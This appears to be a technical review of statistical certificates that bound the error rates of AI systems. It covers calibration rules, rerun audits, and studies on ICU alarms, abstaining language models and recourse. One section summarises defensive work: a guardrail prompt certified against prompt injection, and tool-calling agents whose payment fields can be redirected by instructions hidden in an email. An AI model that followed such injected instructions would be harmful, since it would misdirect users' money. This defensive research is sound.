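If every rerun produced a certified system with a true error rate of 12%, an audit with 91 test items would show violations in about 20% of reruns, even though no certificate was false. A reader who compared this figure with a δ of 5% would wrongly conclude that the theorem had failed. A larger test split solves the problem for most systems, but not for one whose error rate is exactly at the limit.

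It also helps to define a violation more strictly, reporting one only when the lower confidence limit on the test error is above the budget. With 91 items and 95% confidence, this takes at least 20 errors, a measured rate of 22%. False alarms become rare, but many systems that are modestly over budget go unnoticed. The simplest remedy is to publish the measured error rate of every rerun, because a count of reruns over budget does not distinguish a rate of 15.4% from one of 30%.

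### Many splits of one pool

Resplits reuse the same examples, and this causes two separate problems.

The first arises within a single split. When the certification split receives few of the pool's errors, the test split receives more of them. Suppose a frozen threshold lets through 20 of a pool's 168 unanswerable questions, or 11.9%, which is within a 15% budget. Each reshuffle sends 77 questions to certification and 91 to testing. The threshold gets its certificate if at most six of the 20 errors land in the certification split, but then at least 14 land in the test split, which is over budget. About one reshuffle in ten issues a certificate, so the audit would report violations in about 10% of all reshuffles and 100% of certificates, even though δ is 5%. With new test questions from a population with the same error rate, only 19% of the certificates would look violated.

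Zhou and Wang write that under random splits, δ also caps the chance that a certified rule exceeds its budget on the test split. The example shows this isn't strictly true, because the theorem limits the true error rate, not the measured one. The difference didn't matter in practice in their audit, where certified rules exceeded the budget in at most 2% of random splits in every setting.

The second problem is that averaging over more splits cannot correct for an unusual pool. Suppose a threshold lets through 10% of unanswerable questions in the population but, by luck, 9% of the 1,000 in the pool. Ten thousand reshuffles will put the rate at 9% with great precision. If σ is the standard deviation of one result and ρ is the correlation between the results of two resplits over different possible pools, the average of R resplits has variance

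σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/R).

With ρ = 0.1, 100 resplits are worth about nine independent experiments, and no number of resplits is worth more than ten. (Conformal coverage with untied scores is an exception. Its distribution is the same for every pool, so ρ is zero.)

Statisticians have studied the same difficulty in cross-validation. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003), proposed a rough correction for the average error over R random splits. The correction replaces the factor 1/R in the variance with 1/R plus the ratio of test to training examples. With 100 splits and a tenth of the data used for testing, this makes the standard error about 3.5 times larger. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every data distribution. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) found that the usual cross-validation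 intervals can be much too narrow. None of this work is about certificates, and the size of the correction for a violation rate is unknown.

How much the overlap matters depends on the design. Each of Bai and Ramdas's splits uses 66 images from a pool of 10,000, so two splits share less than half an image on average. Their standard errors, computed across splits, are probably close to correct for new images of the same kind. When an audit splits a pool in half, as Zhou and Wang did with their real data, any two calibration halves share about half their examples.

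Zhou and Wang advise publishing violation rates with binomial confidence intervals. Qiao and colleagues decline to give any because their 3,600 splits share users and models. Both positions are reasonable, because the intervals would estimate different quantities. Given a fixed pool, separately drawn resplits are independent, so a binomial interval correctly describes the violation rate over all possible resplits of that pool, but not the rate on newly collected data. In the recommendation study, the interval is not valid even for resplits of the same pool, because different models share the same 40 splits and one unlucky split can affect several of them.

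Qiao and colleagues report plain frequencies instead. Their method exceeded its two harm budgets in 6.6% and 10.7% of splits, although average harm was well within both. This doesn't violate their guarantee, which covers only the average. For differences in recommendation quality, they average the 40 splits for each training seed, then compute an interval from the five seed averages. This is a sensible way to include variation from training, but five is a small sample, and all five seeds use the same users, so the interval leaves out variation from drawing a different dataset.

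### What an audit should report

A reader can judge an audit only with the following information:

- **The number of reruns and what each one repeated.** "100 seeds" may mean 100 new splits, 100 new trainings on one split, or both.
- **The counts of reruns, certificates and violations.** These give the violation rate with either denominator. Leaving out the refusals makes the first denominator impossible to recover.
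- **An interval, with the population it refers to.** No violations in 100 independent reruns only excludes rates above about 3%, and no violations among 18 certificates only excludes rates above 15%. Excluding rates above 1% takes 299 reruns without a violation. If the reruns share a pool, the interval applies to resplits of that pool.
- **The size of the test split and the measured error in each rerun.** For error rates among answered inputs, the relevant size is the number of answered test inputs, which may be far smaller than the split.
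- **A random-split control.** An audit on new groups, such as machine types missing from the calibration data, may find violations because the groups differ or because the code is wrong. Running the same code on the same data with the groups mixed at random separates the two explanations. If the violations disappear, the difference between the groups is the likely cause.

Zhou and Wang also ask for the type of bound, the value of δ and the frozen scores. Anyone with the scores can repeat the reshuffling and choose another denominator or test size. Checking a full rerun also requires the training code, the data and the seeds.

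## Which calibration rules keep to their error budget across random splits?

How often a calibrated system may exceed its error budget across random splits depends on the rule used to choose its threshold. The naive rule picks the loosest threshold whose error rate on the calibration data is under budget, and it has no guarantee. A more careful rule requires an upper confidence limit on the error rate to be within budget, but it doesn't correct for the number of thresholds tried. Adding that correction guarantees that the error rate stays within budget with high probability. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the average error rate across splits is within budget.

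### Thresholds chosen without a bound

Zhou and Wang compared the naive rule with three corrected bounds. In their synthetic experiment, 10%, 30% or 50% of inputs were errors. A detector gave each input a normally distributed risk score, with a mean 1.5 standard deviations higher for errors, and the system answered every input that scored below the threshold. Each trial used 200 calibration inputs and 5,000 test inputs, with 100 trials per setting and δ = 10%.

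The table shows average answer rates and the share of all trials in which the naive rule exceeded its error budget. The corrected bounds, two of which are in the table, never exceeded it.

| Errors among all inputs | Budget | Naive: answer rate | Naive: over budget | Clopper-Pearson: answer rate | Hoeffding: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 84.7% | 49% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 98.2% | 9% | 54.5% | 0% |
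| 10% | 20% | 99.4% | 0% | 98.7% | 76.2% |
| 30% | 5% | 40.1% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 10% | 59.0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 83.1% | 59% | 48.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 16.8% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 26.8% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 45.4% | 54% | 4.3% | 0% |

The naive rule picks the loosest threshold whose calibration error is within the budget, so that error is usually just under the budget. The true error rate at such a threshold is about as likely to be above the budget as below it. Searching through 200 thresholds makes exceeding the budget more likely, because the search favours thresholds where the calibration data happened to contain few errors. The rule kept to its budget reliably only where the budget was hardly a constraint. With 10% errors and a 20% budget, for example, the system could safely answer everything.

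Real data gave similar results. Zhou and Wang took stored scores from four detectors of abnormal machine sounds and one detector of AI-generated images and divided each pool in half at random 50 times. The naive rule exceeded its budget in 20–68% of the sound splits and 34–52% of the image splits. The 68% came from a weak sound detector with a 20% budget, for which the rule answered only 3.3% of clips. The search had probably found small groups of clips that happened to contain few errors.

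The corrected bounds produced 2 violations in 3,000 runs on the same real scores. Both came from one sound detector at a 40% budget, one with the Clopper-Pearson bound and one with a betting bound, so a single unlucky split may explain both.

### Hoeffding, Clopper-Pearson and betting bounds

Each of the three bounds converts the number of errors among k answered calibration inputs into an upper limit on the true error rate. The limit is too low with probability at most δ′, the failure probability allowed for a single threshold.

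The Hoeffding bound adds a fixed margin to the observed rate p̂:

p̂ + √( ln(1/δ′) / (2k) ).

The margin is the same whether p̂ is 1% or 50%. It has to be wide enough for outcomes as variable as coin flips, although the number of errors varies much less when errors are rare.

The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the exact binomial probabilities, so it is tighter when the error rate is low. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) prove in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* that it is never looser than the Hoeffding bound at the same confidence.

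Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting bound treats the calibration data as a series of bets. To test whether the true error rate could be as high as 10%, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that errors are rarer than that. With the largest stake that Zhou and Wang allow, each correct answer multiplies the money by 1.1 and each error cuts it to a tenth. If the true rate is 10%, the bets are fair, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The chance of ever multiplying the money by 1/δ′ is then at most δ′, so doing so is strong evidence that the error rate is below 10%. The upper limit on the error rate is the lowest rate that the bets rule out. In practice, the stakes vary with the errors seen so far.

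For a true error rate of 10% and 200 inputs, Zhou and Wang found average 95% upper limits of 18.7% with Hoeffding, 15.6% with betting and 14.3% with Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the natural choice when each answer is either right or wrong. Betting also works for graded losses, such as the share of polyp pixels missed, where Clopper-Pearson's binomial formula does not apply.

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) states that the betting bound is provably tighter than Clopper-Pearson, but neither allowed a higher answer rate in every experiment. On one dataset with a 1% error budget, Clopper-Pearson allowed an answer rate of 48.5% and betting allowed 6.0%. On a smaller dataset with a 20% budget, betting allowed 41.1% and Clopper-Pearson allowed 32.9%.

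### The least data that can certify anything

A perfect detector makes no errors on the inputs it answers, but a bound still needs enough of those inputs. With no errors among k answered inputs, Zhou and Wang derive these requirements:

- Hoeffding: k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / (2α²)
- Clopper-Pearson: k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/(1 − α))

The experiments split a δ of 10% across 200 candidate thresholds, which leaves δ′ = 0.05% for each. At a 10% budget, Clopper-Pearson needs 73 answered inputs, betting with the maximum stake needs 80, and Hoeffding needs just over 380. The calibration set has only 200 inputs, so Hoeffding cannot certify a 10% budget even for a perfect detector, which is why its column contains zeros.

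The next table applies these formulas to other cases with δ = 10%. Its last row gives the corresponding minimum for conformal risk control, which follows from that method's extra 1/(n + 1) term.

| Rule | Error-free examples for a 10% budget | 5% budget | 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, one fixed threshold | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| Clopper-Pearson, 200 candidates | 73 | 149 | 757 |
| Hoeffding, one fixed threshold | 116 | 461 | 11,513 |
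| Hoeffding, 200 candidates | 381 | 1,521 | 38,005 |
| Conformal risk control (average only) | 9 | 19 | 99 |

Clopper-Pearson's requirement grows roughly in proportion to 1/α and Hoeffding's to 1/α², so the gap widens as budgets get stricter.

These minimums matter most for small groups. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software that confirms from surgical video that the surgeon has exposed the right anatomy before clipping. They wanted a separate guarantee for videos on which expert raters disagreed. One of their datasets had 20 such videos for calibration, but a 10% budget requires at least 22, so no threshold could pass.

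Real detectors need far more data than perfect ones. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026), the task is to silence false heart alarms in intensive care while limiting the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. With 59 candidate thresholds, a 5% budget and δ = 5%, the formula requires 138 silenced alarms, all of them false. Syed and Yasaei project that their model would need about 2,000 calibration alarms before every run could produce a certificate.

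### When a search needs no correction

The Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates, is always valid, but some error rates do not require it. Basu limits the share of all queries that a system answers incorrectly. This share can only rise as the system answers more queries. Xiang and colleagues use the same property, and *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves in detail why it makes a correction unnecessary.

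Suppose t is the tightest threshold whose true error rate is over budget. The chosen threshold can be over budget only if it is at least as loose as t. Loosening a threshold never removes calibration errors, so if the chosen threshold passed its test, t would have passed too. Because t does not depend on the calibration data, it passes with probability at most δ. The search therefore chooses an over-budget threshold with probability at most δ, the same bound as for a single test.

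Basu compared answer rates with and without the correction, using 549 calibration queries, 100 candidate thresholds and a 10% budget. Under the Hoeffding bound, the system could answer 73.8% of queries with the correction and 94.0% without it. Under Clopper-Pearson without the correction, it could answer all of them. Basu found no violations on the two datasets with real model scores, but used only one split of each, so this is little evidence about reruns.

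The argument fails for the error rate among answered inputs, which does not always rise with the answer rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the correction another way, by fixing an order of thresholds in advance, testing each at the full δ, and stopping at the first failure. This works badly if the strictest threshold comes first and almost no inputs pass it. In 15 of Syed and Yasaei's 18 runs, the strictest threshold silenced no alarms, so there was no evidence about its error rate and the procedure would have stopped immediately. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a compromise that starts at several points in the order and divides δ among the starting points only.

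### ICU alarms: four rules on the same scores

Syed and Yasaei also compared all four kinds of rule on the same model scores. They divided 5,037 expert-labelled alarms into five parts, held out each part in turn for testing, and trained with three random seeds for each split, giving 15 runs. They used the same 59 candidate thresholds for all four rules.

| Budget | Rule | Runs that silenced any alarms | Of these, over budget | False alarms silenced, average of all 15 runs |
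|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Naive | 13 | 7 | 37.0% |
| 2% | Clopper-Pearson, uncorrected | 6 | 0 | 12.2% |
| 2% | Clopper-Pearson, corrected | 0 | – | 0% |
| 2% | Split conformal | 15 | 7 | 45.1% |
| 5% | Naive | 15 | 10 | 82.8% |
| 5% | Clopper-Pearson, uncorrected | 14 | 3 | 71.7% |
| 5% | Clopper-Pearson, corrected | 14 | 0 | 57.3% |
| 5% | Split conformal | 15 | 0 | 68.3% |
| 10% | Naive | 15 | 5 | 91.3% |
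| 10% | Clopper-Pearson, uncorrected | 15 | 1 | 90.0% |
| 10% | Clopper-Pearson, corrected | 15 | 0 | 88.9% |
| 10% | Split conformal | 15 | 0 | 82.5% |

Only the corrected bound guaranteed with 95% confidence that the share of genuine alarms among those silenced would stay within budget. The uncorrected bound would have given the same guarantee for a single threshold chosen in advance, but not for the best of 59 thresholds. Split conformal prediction controls a different quantity, which counts the genuine alarms silenced without dividing by the total number silenced, and it controls this quantity only on average. Its seven overshoots at the 2% budget therefore do not violate its guarantee.

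The experiment is too small to confirm that the corrected bound stays within its 5% failure allowance. Even 14 independent runs without a violation would only exclude failure rates above about 19%, and these runs are not independent because they share data. The evidence against the naive rule is much clearer, since it exceeded a 5% error budget in 10 of 15 runs. A single split could easily have missed these failures. On the benchmark's official split, where the model was stronger and the calibration set larger, all four rules stayed within budgets of 2% and above.

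### Guardrail prompts and tool calls

Jawad and colleagues certified a guardrail, a language model prompted to block malicious inputs. The error budget limits the share of attacks it lets through. Their method repeatedly rewrites the prompt, using restricted feedback from the certification data, and issues a certificate only if a corrected bound is within budget. They repeated the whole search on 50 random splits of a set of prompt-injection attacks (hidden instructions in otherwise harmless text), with δ = 10%.

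At a 20% budget, the method certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 splits, and all 49 prompts stayed within budget on the test data. At a 30% budget, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, again without a violation. If we ignore the overlap between splits, 49 certificates without a violation rule out violation rates above about 6%, which is within the guarantee.

The average share of attacks missed on the test data was 9% at the 20% budget and 15% at the 30% budget. These rates are well below budget partly because a prompt has to pass a bound on the roughly 120 attacks in the training split before the method checks it on the certification split, and because the failure allowance shrinks as the search continues.

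Rahman and colleagues studied language models that act through software tools, for example by making a payment. An attacker may hide text in an email to change which account receives the money. Their method scores each field of a tool call for outside influence and blocks fields that score too high. It sets a separate threshold for each type of field using conformal risk control, whose guarantee holds only on average. They also prove a high-probability version that uses Clopper-Pearson bounds.

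The test of the average version used 20 random splits of stored records from each of six language models, with a 2% error budget for fields such as recipients and accounts. With the score that a deployed system could use, errors stayed within budget on all 20 splits for five models and on 19 for the sixth. That is one violation in 120 splits, far fewer than control of the average allows.

The average violation rate was at most 0.2%, a tenth of the budget, whereas the average loss in the polyp experiment was almost at its limit. The calibration sets had 145 to 531 relevant fields, so the 1/(n + 1) term used only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points of the budget. Ties may explain much of the remaining gap. If many hijacked fields have nearly the same score, a slightly looser threshold would let them all through and exceed the budget. The low violation rate therefore depends on these scores, and other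 systems with the same guarantee may exceed their budgets much more often.

### Why corrected bounds show so few violations

A δ of 10% allows 10 violations in 100 calibrations, but audits of corrected bounds often find none. This is partly because of refusals, but more because of the correction. In Zhou and Wang's synthetic experiment, a threshold exactly at the budget has at most a 0.05% chance of passing. Adding up this chance over 200 thresholds gives 10%, but the model answers almost the same inputs at neighbouring thresholds, so they tend to pass or fail together. The chance that any over-budget threshold passes is therefore well below 10%.

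Error counts are also whole numbers, which makes even a single Clopper-Pearson test stricter than its nominal level δ. With one fixed threshold, a 10% error budget and δ = 10%, a system that answers 37 inputs passes only if it makes no errors. A system whose true error rate is exactly 10% does this 2.0% of the time. With 38 inputs the test allows one error, and the same system passes 9.5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson bound therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ, not exactly 1 − δ as Basu states.

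An uncorrected search is much less conservative when the error rate can only rise as the threshold loosens. If the candidate thresholds are closely spaced and some are over budget, the chosen threshold's true error rate should exceed the budget in nearly a fraction δ of calibrations, apart from rounding. Finding no violations in thousands of such calibrations would be a reason to check the code.

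### Refusals and low answer rates

The extra caution can make a certified system useless. In Zhou and Wang's setting with 30% errors and a 10% error budget, a system whose threshold was set using the true score distributions could answer 57% of inputs and stay within budget. With the Clopper-Pearson rule, the system answered almost none, because 200 calibration inputs were too few to prove that such a threshold was safe.

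Correcting for multiple thresholds reduces performance most when the data barely support the error budget. At a 10% budget, correcting for 59 thresholds lowered the share of false ICU alarms silenced from 90.0% to 88.9%. At 5%, it lowered the share by 14 percentage points, and at 2%, no threshold satisfied the corrected bound in any run.

Adding candidates can reduce the number of runs that produce a certificate. In a stricter version of the ICU experiment, Syed and Yasaei chose a threshold on one part of the calibration data and tested it on another. At a 5% budget, a list of 3 candidates produced certificates in 1 of 15 runs, 30 candidates in 7, and 885 candidates in 1. The short list may have contained no good threshold. The longest list also varied a heart-signal quality score, which did not improve the results but made the correction much stricter.

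Guarantees for several groups have a similar drawback. Xiang and colleagues required one threshold to meet a 10% error budget for all unsafe videos, disputed videos, each equipment vendor and country group, and confirmations that came too early. On 300 test videos, the software wrongly confirmed 2 of 39 disputed cases, compared with 8 under standard conformal calibration. But it confirmed only 10% of the safe procedures in time, down from 35%.

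Rahman and colleagues report a comparable loss for tool calls. When the system rejected every flagged call, the models completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 35.1% without a defence. Restoring flagged fields to trusted values raised the completion rate to 25.2%.

Averaging error rates over reruns also hides refusals if refused runs count as zero error. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that may abstain, avoids this by labelling such runs "not certified" and leaving their error rate undefined.

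## Do some models obtain certificates more reliably than others when everything is rerun?

In Wagner's audit of language models that may abstain, one model obtained a certificate in 68 of 100 reruns and another in only 18. Much of this gap can come from a few wrong answers in a small certification split. The more successful model was also the largest and most accurate of the four, but the audit gives little evidence that larger models are easier to certify.

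### Two ways to fail at abstention

Wagner tests whether language models answer unanswerable questions and whether they give wrong answers to answerable ones. The questions come from the SelfAware dataset, with 150 of each type per model (120 of each for Qwen2.5-3B). Each model responds to every question once. Comparing its responses with reference answers shows which answerable questions it got right.

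The system then uses two scores to decide which answers to release. One is the model's confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer. The other comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations at the end of the question, before the model starts answering, to predict whether the question is answerable.

Wagner rates such scores by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random answerable question scores higher than a random unanswerable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe reaches 0.97 to 0.99, while a classifier trained on confidence measures reaches 0.54 to 0.67. Some of the probe's success comes from the wording of the questions, since a classifier given only which words they contain reaches 0.87.

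The system releases an answer only if both scores clear their thresholds. Wagner chooses the pair of thresholds that keeps the most correct answers on the tuning split while meeting the 15% budget for unanswerable questions and the 50% budget for wrong answers.

The second budget is lenient. Llama-3.1-8B gets 42% of answerable questions right. If the system kept 59% of those correct answers and let through half the wrong ones, 54% of its answers to answerable questions would be wrong. Tighter wrong-answer budgets failed for every model, partly because each certification split contained only 18 to 23 wrong answers.

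The test on CREPE uses 500 real user questions with sound premises and 500 with false ones. It has one threshold, on the probe's score, and one budget, which allows the system to answer at most 15% of the false-premise questions. Wording is a much weaker clue to whether a premise is false here, and the probe's AUROC is 0.69 to 0.73.

For each of four models, Wagner then reran everything except the language model itself 100 times.

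### What the 100 reruns found

| Dataset | Model | Certificates in 100 reruns | 95% interval | Violated certificates | 95% upper bound on violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 11–27 | 1 (5.6%) | 24% |
| SelfAware | Qwen2.5-3B | 32 | 23–42 | 0 | 8.9% |
| SelfAware | Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 14–31 | 1 (4.5%) | 20% |
| SelfAware | Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 58–77 | 0 | 4.3% |
| CREPE | Gemma 2 2B | 55 | 45–65 | 0 | 5.3% |
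| CREPE | Qwen2.5-3B | 53 | 43–63 | 0 | 5.5% |
| CREPE | Qwen2.5-7B | 45 | 35–55 | 0 | 6.4% |
| CREPE | Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 43–63 | 2 (3.8%) | 11% |

The table gives violation rates as shares of issued certificates, not of all reruns. Two of the 140 SelfAware certificates exceeded the wrong-answer budget on the test split, and none exceeded the unanswerable-question budget.

The violation rates are consistent with the 5% allowed for each bound, as Wagner concludes, but the audit could not have detected a moderately higher rate for most of the models. For example, one violation among Gemma's 18 certificates is compatible with a true rate above 20%. Llama obtained more certificates than Gemma, but the audit provides no good evidence that Llama's are more trustworthy.

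The intervals apply only to resplits of these questions. Each model has only 240 or 300 SelfAware questions, so a new sample of questions could move an issue rate well outside its interval.

The Llama policies obtained certificates more often but were less useful, keeping 59% of correct answers on average, compared with 70% for Qwen2.5-7B and 65% for Gemma. These shares had standard deviations of 14 to 16 percentage points across reruns, mostly because the test splits were small. The original test splits contained only 8 to 16 correct answers for these four models.

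### How a single answer changes the verdict

Suppose the certification split contains 22 wrong answers. The Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence is 0.47 if the system lets through six of them and 0.52 if it lets through seven, so it can let through at most six and still meet the 50% budget.

A policy with a true rate of 30% is well within budget. The number of wrong answers it lets through follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 6.6. The chance of six or fewer is 49%, so the policy gets its certificate about half the time.

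One more wrong answer in the split makes a surprising difference to whether a policy passes. With 23 wrong answers instead of 22, the system can let through seven and still pass, and the same policy passes 62% of the time. In Wagner's original split, Gemma's policy let through 7 of 22 wrong answers and failed, while Qwen2.5-14B's let through 7 of 23 and passed.

| True share of wrong answers let through | Chance of passing with 22 wrong answers | With 23 | With 100 |
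|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 93% | almost 100% |
| 30% | 49% | 62% | 99% |
| 40% | 16% | 24% | 62% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% |

Tuning makes the problem worse because it selects thresholds that keep as many correct answers as possible, and looser thresholds also let through more wrong ones. The chosen policy therefore tends to leave less room under the budget than a more cautious one would.

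Modest differences between policies can produce large differences in issue rates. If only the wrong-answer test mattered, and all of a model's reruns produced policies that let through the same true share of wrong answers, an issue rate of 18% with 22 wrong answers would imply that this share is about 39%. An issue rate of 68% with 18 wrong answers would imply about 26%. Gemma and Llama could therefore differ by only 13 percentage points in the share of wrong answers let through, which is what the certificate limits.

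Models must also meet the unanswerable-question budget, which was stricter for Qwen2.5-3B. Its original certification split had 28 unanswerable questions, and it could pass only by answering none of them. The other models had 41 and could answer up to two. A system that answers 2% of unanswerable questions in the long run would meet the budget 95% of the time with 41 questions but only 57% of the time with 28.

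### Does repeatability come with scale?

Wagner argues that the wrong-answer budget becomes easier to certify as models grow more accurate, and that at 8 billion parameters certification is "not just possible but repeatable". The next table lists the SelfAware issue rates alongside three possible explanations. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The counts come from the original certification split.

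| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | AUROC of confidence | Unanswerable questions / wrong answers | Certificates in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 0.82 | 41 / 22 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 0.80 | 28 / 18 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 0.77 | 41 / 22 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 0.84 | 41 / 18 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37% | 0.64 | 41 / 23 | Not rerun |

Model size does not explain the pattern well. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are almost equally large, yet one obtained 22 certificates and the other 68. Within the Qwen family, the 3B model obtained ten more certificates than the 7B model despite having a smaller sample. That difference could be chance, but it isn't evidence that larger models do better. The 14B model would be the obvious test, but the rerun results omit it. On the original split, it obtained its certificate with seven wrong answers, the most allowed.

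Accuracy explains less of the difference between models than it seems to, because the budget limits the share of wrong answers that get through, not the number of wrong answers a model gives. A system that released 30% of all answers at random would let through 30% of the wrong ones whether the model's accuracy was 20% or 90%. Accuracy can still matter indirectly. A less accurate model leaves the tuning step with few correct answers to use, so its thresholds will be noisier. But a more accurate model leaves fewer wrong answers for the certification test, which makes the test harder to pass.

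A policy for Gemma that merged the two scores into one passed both budgets on the original split and kept 88% of the correct answers in the test split, though that was only seven out of eight. This contradicts Wagner's claim that the low accuracy of the 2B and 3B models forces them to abstain almost completely.

Score quality explains the ranking somewhat better. Llama has the best confidence score, and its probe also helps catch wrong answers. Used alone on the original split, the probe let through 2 of Llama's 18 wrong answers and 8 of Gemma's 22. But score quality doesn't explain why Gemma, with the second-best confidence score, came last. The AUROC estimates have margins of about ±0.1, so they can't reliably rank these models.

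On CREPE, where all models were tested on the same number of questions and their probes were about equally good, the issue rates ranged from 45 to 55, a spread no wider than chance would produce. A system that answers 8.8% of false-premise questions, as two of the models did on the original test split, passes a test on 77 such questions 48% of the time, which is close to the rate in the reruns. With 300 false-premise questions, the same system would pass about 95% of the time.

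A 68% issue rate also doesn't make Llama's certificates repeatable. Two random reruns for Llama give the same verdict 56% of the time, because often only one of them produces a certificate. Two reruns for Gemma agree 70% of the time, usually because neither produces one. On CREPE, agreement is close to 50% for every model.

### Changing one factor at a time

Wagner's models differ in accuracy, score quality and sample size all at once. Other experiments separate these factors better.

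In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared methods that differed only in the score, using the same 15 splits for each. The data were 2,326 answers to competition mathematics problems, of which 99 were wrong. Each method had to find a rule for releasing answers that certifiably kept the error rate among released answers below a target.

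Their own method has a model solve the problem again, several times if necessary, and releases the answer if enough of the new solutions agree with it. The alternatives included a language model prompted to judge the answer, trained reward models that grade either the reasoning steps or the finished solution, and the confidence of the model that wrote the answer.

| Score | Wrong answers kept when all methods release equally many | Splits certified at 0.75% | At 1% | At 1.5% | At 2% |
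|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving again | 44 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Prompted judge | 60 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Process reward model | 97 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Math-Shepherd (older process reward model) | 164 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Outcome reward model | 195 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Model's stated confidence | 372 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Confidence ranked answers better than chance but never succeeded, because it accepted too many wrong answers. About 4.3% of the answers in the pool are wrong. A single new solution agrees with 80.2% of the right answers and 9.0% of the wrong ones, so only 0.5% of the answers that pass this check are wrong. At the cutoff that best separates right from wrong answers, the confidence check accepts 72.5% of the right answers and 54.5% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 3.2% are wrong, which is above every target in the table.

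At a 1% target, the same answers and splits gave 15 certificates or none, depending on the score. The exact counts may be somewhat unreliable because five models attempted the same 500 problems and the statistical test treats their answers as independent. Zhou and Wang's detectors show the same pattern. At a 40% budget, the image detector, with an AUROC of 0.835, could answer 72% of inputs, while sound detectors with AUROCs near 0.65 could answer almost none.

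Syed and Yasaei's experiment on heart alarms shows the effect of sample size, since it tested the same networks, with about 15 million parameters each, in two versions of the certification. With a 5% budget and 59 candidate thresholds, 14 of 15 runs obtained a certificate when the certification used all the calibration alarms. In the stricter version, which used only part of those alarms, 6 runs obtained one.

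Syed and Yasaei call a failure model-limited if the observed error rate exceeds the limit, and sample-limited if the observed rate is within the limit but its upper bound is not. All three failures of Wagner's two-threshold policy on the original SelfAware split were sample-limited. Gemma let through 32% of wrong answers and Qwen2.5-7B 41%, both under the 50% limit. Qwen2.5-3B failed because of one unanswerable question in 28, a rate also within its limit. More certification data might have reversed all three results without any change to the models.

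Accuracy matters directly when the budget applies to the error rate among released answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple bound. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of all inputs, and the system answers a share p of them with an error rate of at most α. Even if the model would have been wrong on every input that the system declined, μ can be at most αp + (1 − p). The system must therefore abstain on at least

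(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the inputs. No score or sample size can get around this.

Larger Qwen2.5 models did better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The error rate fell from 55% at 3 billion parameters to 45% at 7 billion, 34% at 14 billion and 27% at 72 billion. With a 10% error budget, the minimum abstention rate therefore falls from 50% to 39%, 27% and 19%. On a task of finding names in news text, the 72B model's error rate was 24%, and Kotte could certify it at a 25% budget. How much a system must abstain beyond the minimum depends on how well its score ranks the answers and how much calibration data it has.

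Kotte also repeated the calibration on 200 random splits of stored outputs from six models between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Out of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and budget, one type of bound certified 72 on average, with 95% of splits giving between 68 and 75. The total is stable, but Kotte does not report which models gained or lost certificates between splits. The per-model violation figures are also hard to use because an appendix table from an earlier run marks 29 test results as over budget, 22 of them for Ministral-8B, whereas the recomputed results contain a single over-budget combination in five splits.

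### Boosted trees, tool calls and judges

There is little evidence about other kinds of model. No study cited here compares several model classes using the same data, budget and split sizes, so we can't rank them by how often they obtain certificates.

The largest set of reruns outside language models concerns boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) studies recourse, which means that someone a model has rejected, for example for a loan, could reverse the decision with a change that takes limited effort. It certifies that at least a given share of rejected people have recourse. It compares two training methods in 12 settings, which combine six datasets with two limits on effort. Each setting had six training seeds and 200 calibration splits per seed, with δ = 10%.

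| Guaranteed share of rejected people with recourse | Settings in which the older method, RABIT, succeeded | Settings in which CERBO succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 50% | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 70% | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

A method succeeded in a setting if at least half of the reruns produced a qualifying model. CERBO and RABIT train the same type of model, and their results were selected and certified by the same rule. CERBO does better because an engineer can request a recourse rate in advance, so some of its models land just above the guarantee with little loss of accuracy. RABIT has a setting that makes the recourse rate jump abruptly, which leaves gaps between the available models. Differences within a model class can therefore be as large as any in Wagner's comparison of language models.

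Violations were rare for both methods, at 0.4% of certified deployments for CERBO and 0.8% for RABIT, although CERBO's worst setting reached 9.0%. Hossain and colleagues also audited ordinary boosted trees built with XGBoost and LightGBM, and the bound failed in 8.5% of calibration draws, much closer to the permitted 10%. A likely reason is that auditing one finished model requires no correction for choosing among several candidates, so the bound is less conservative.

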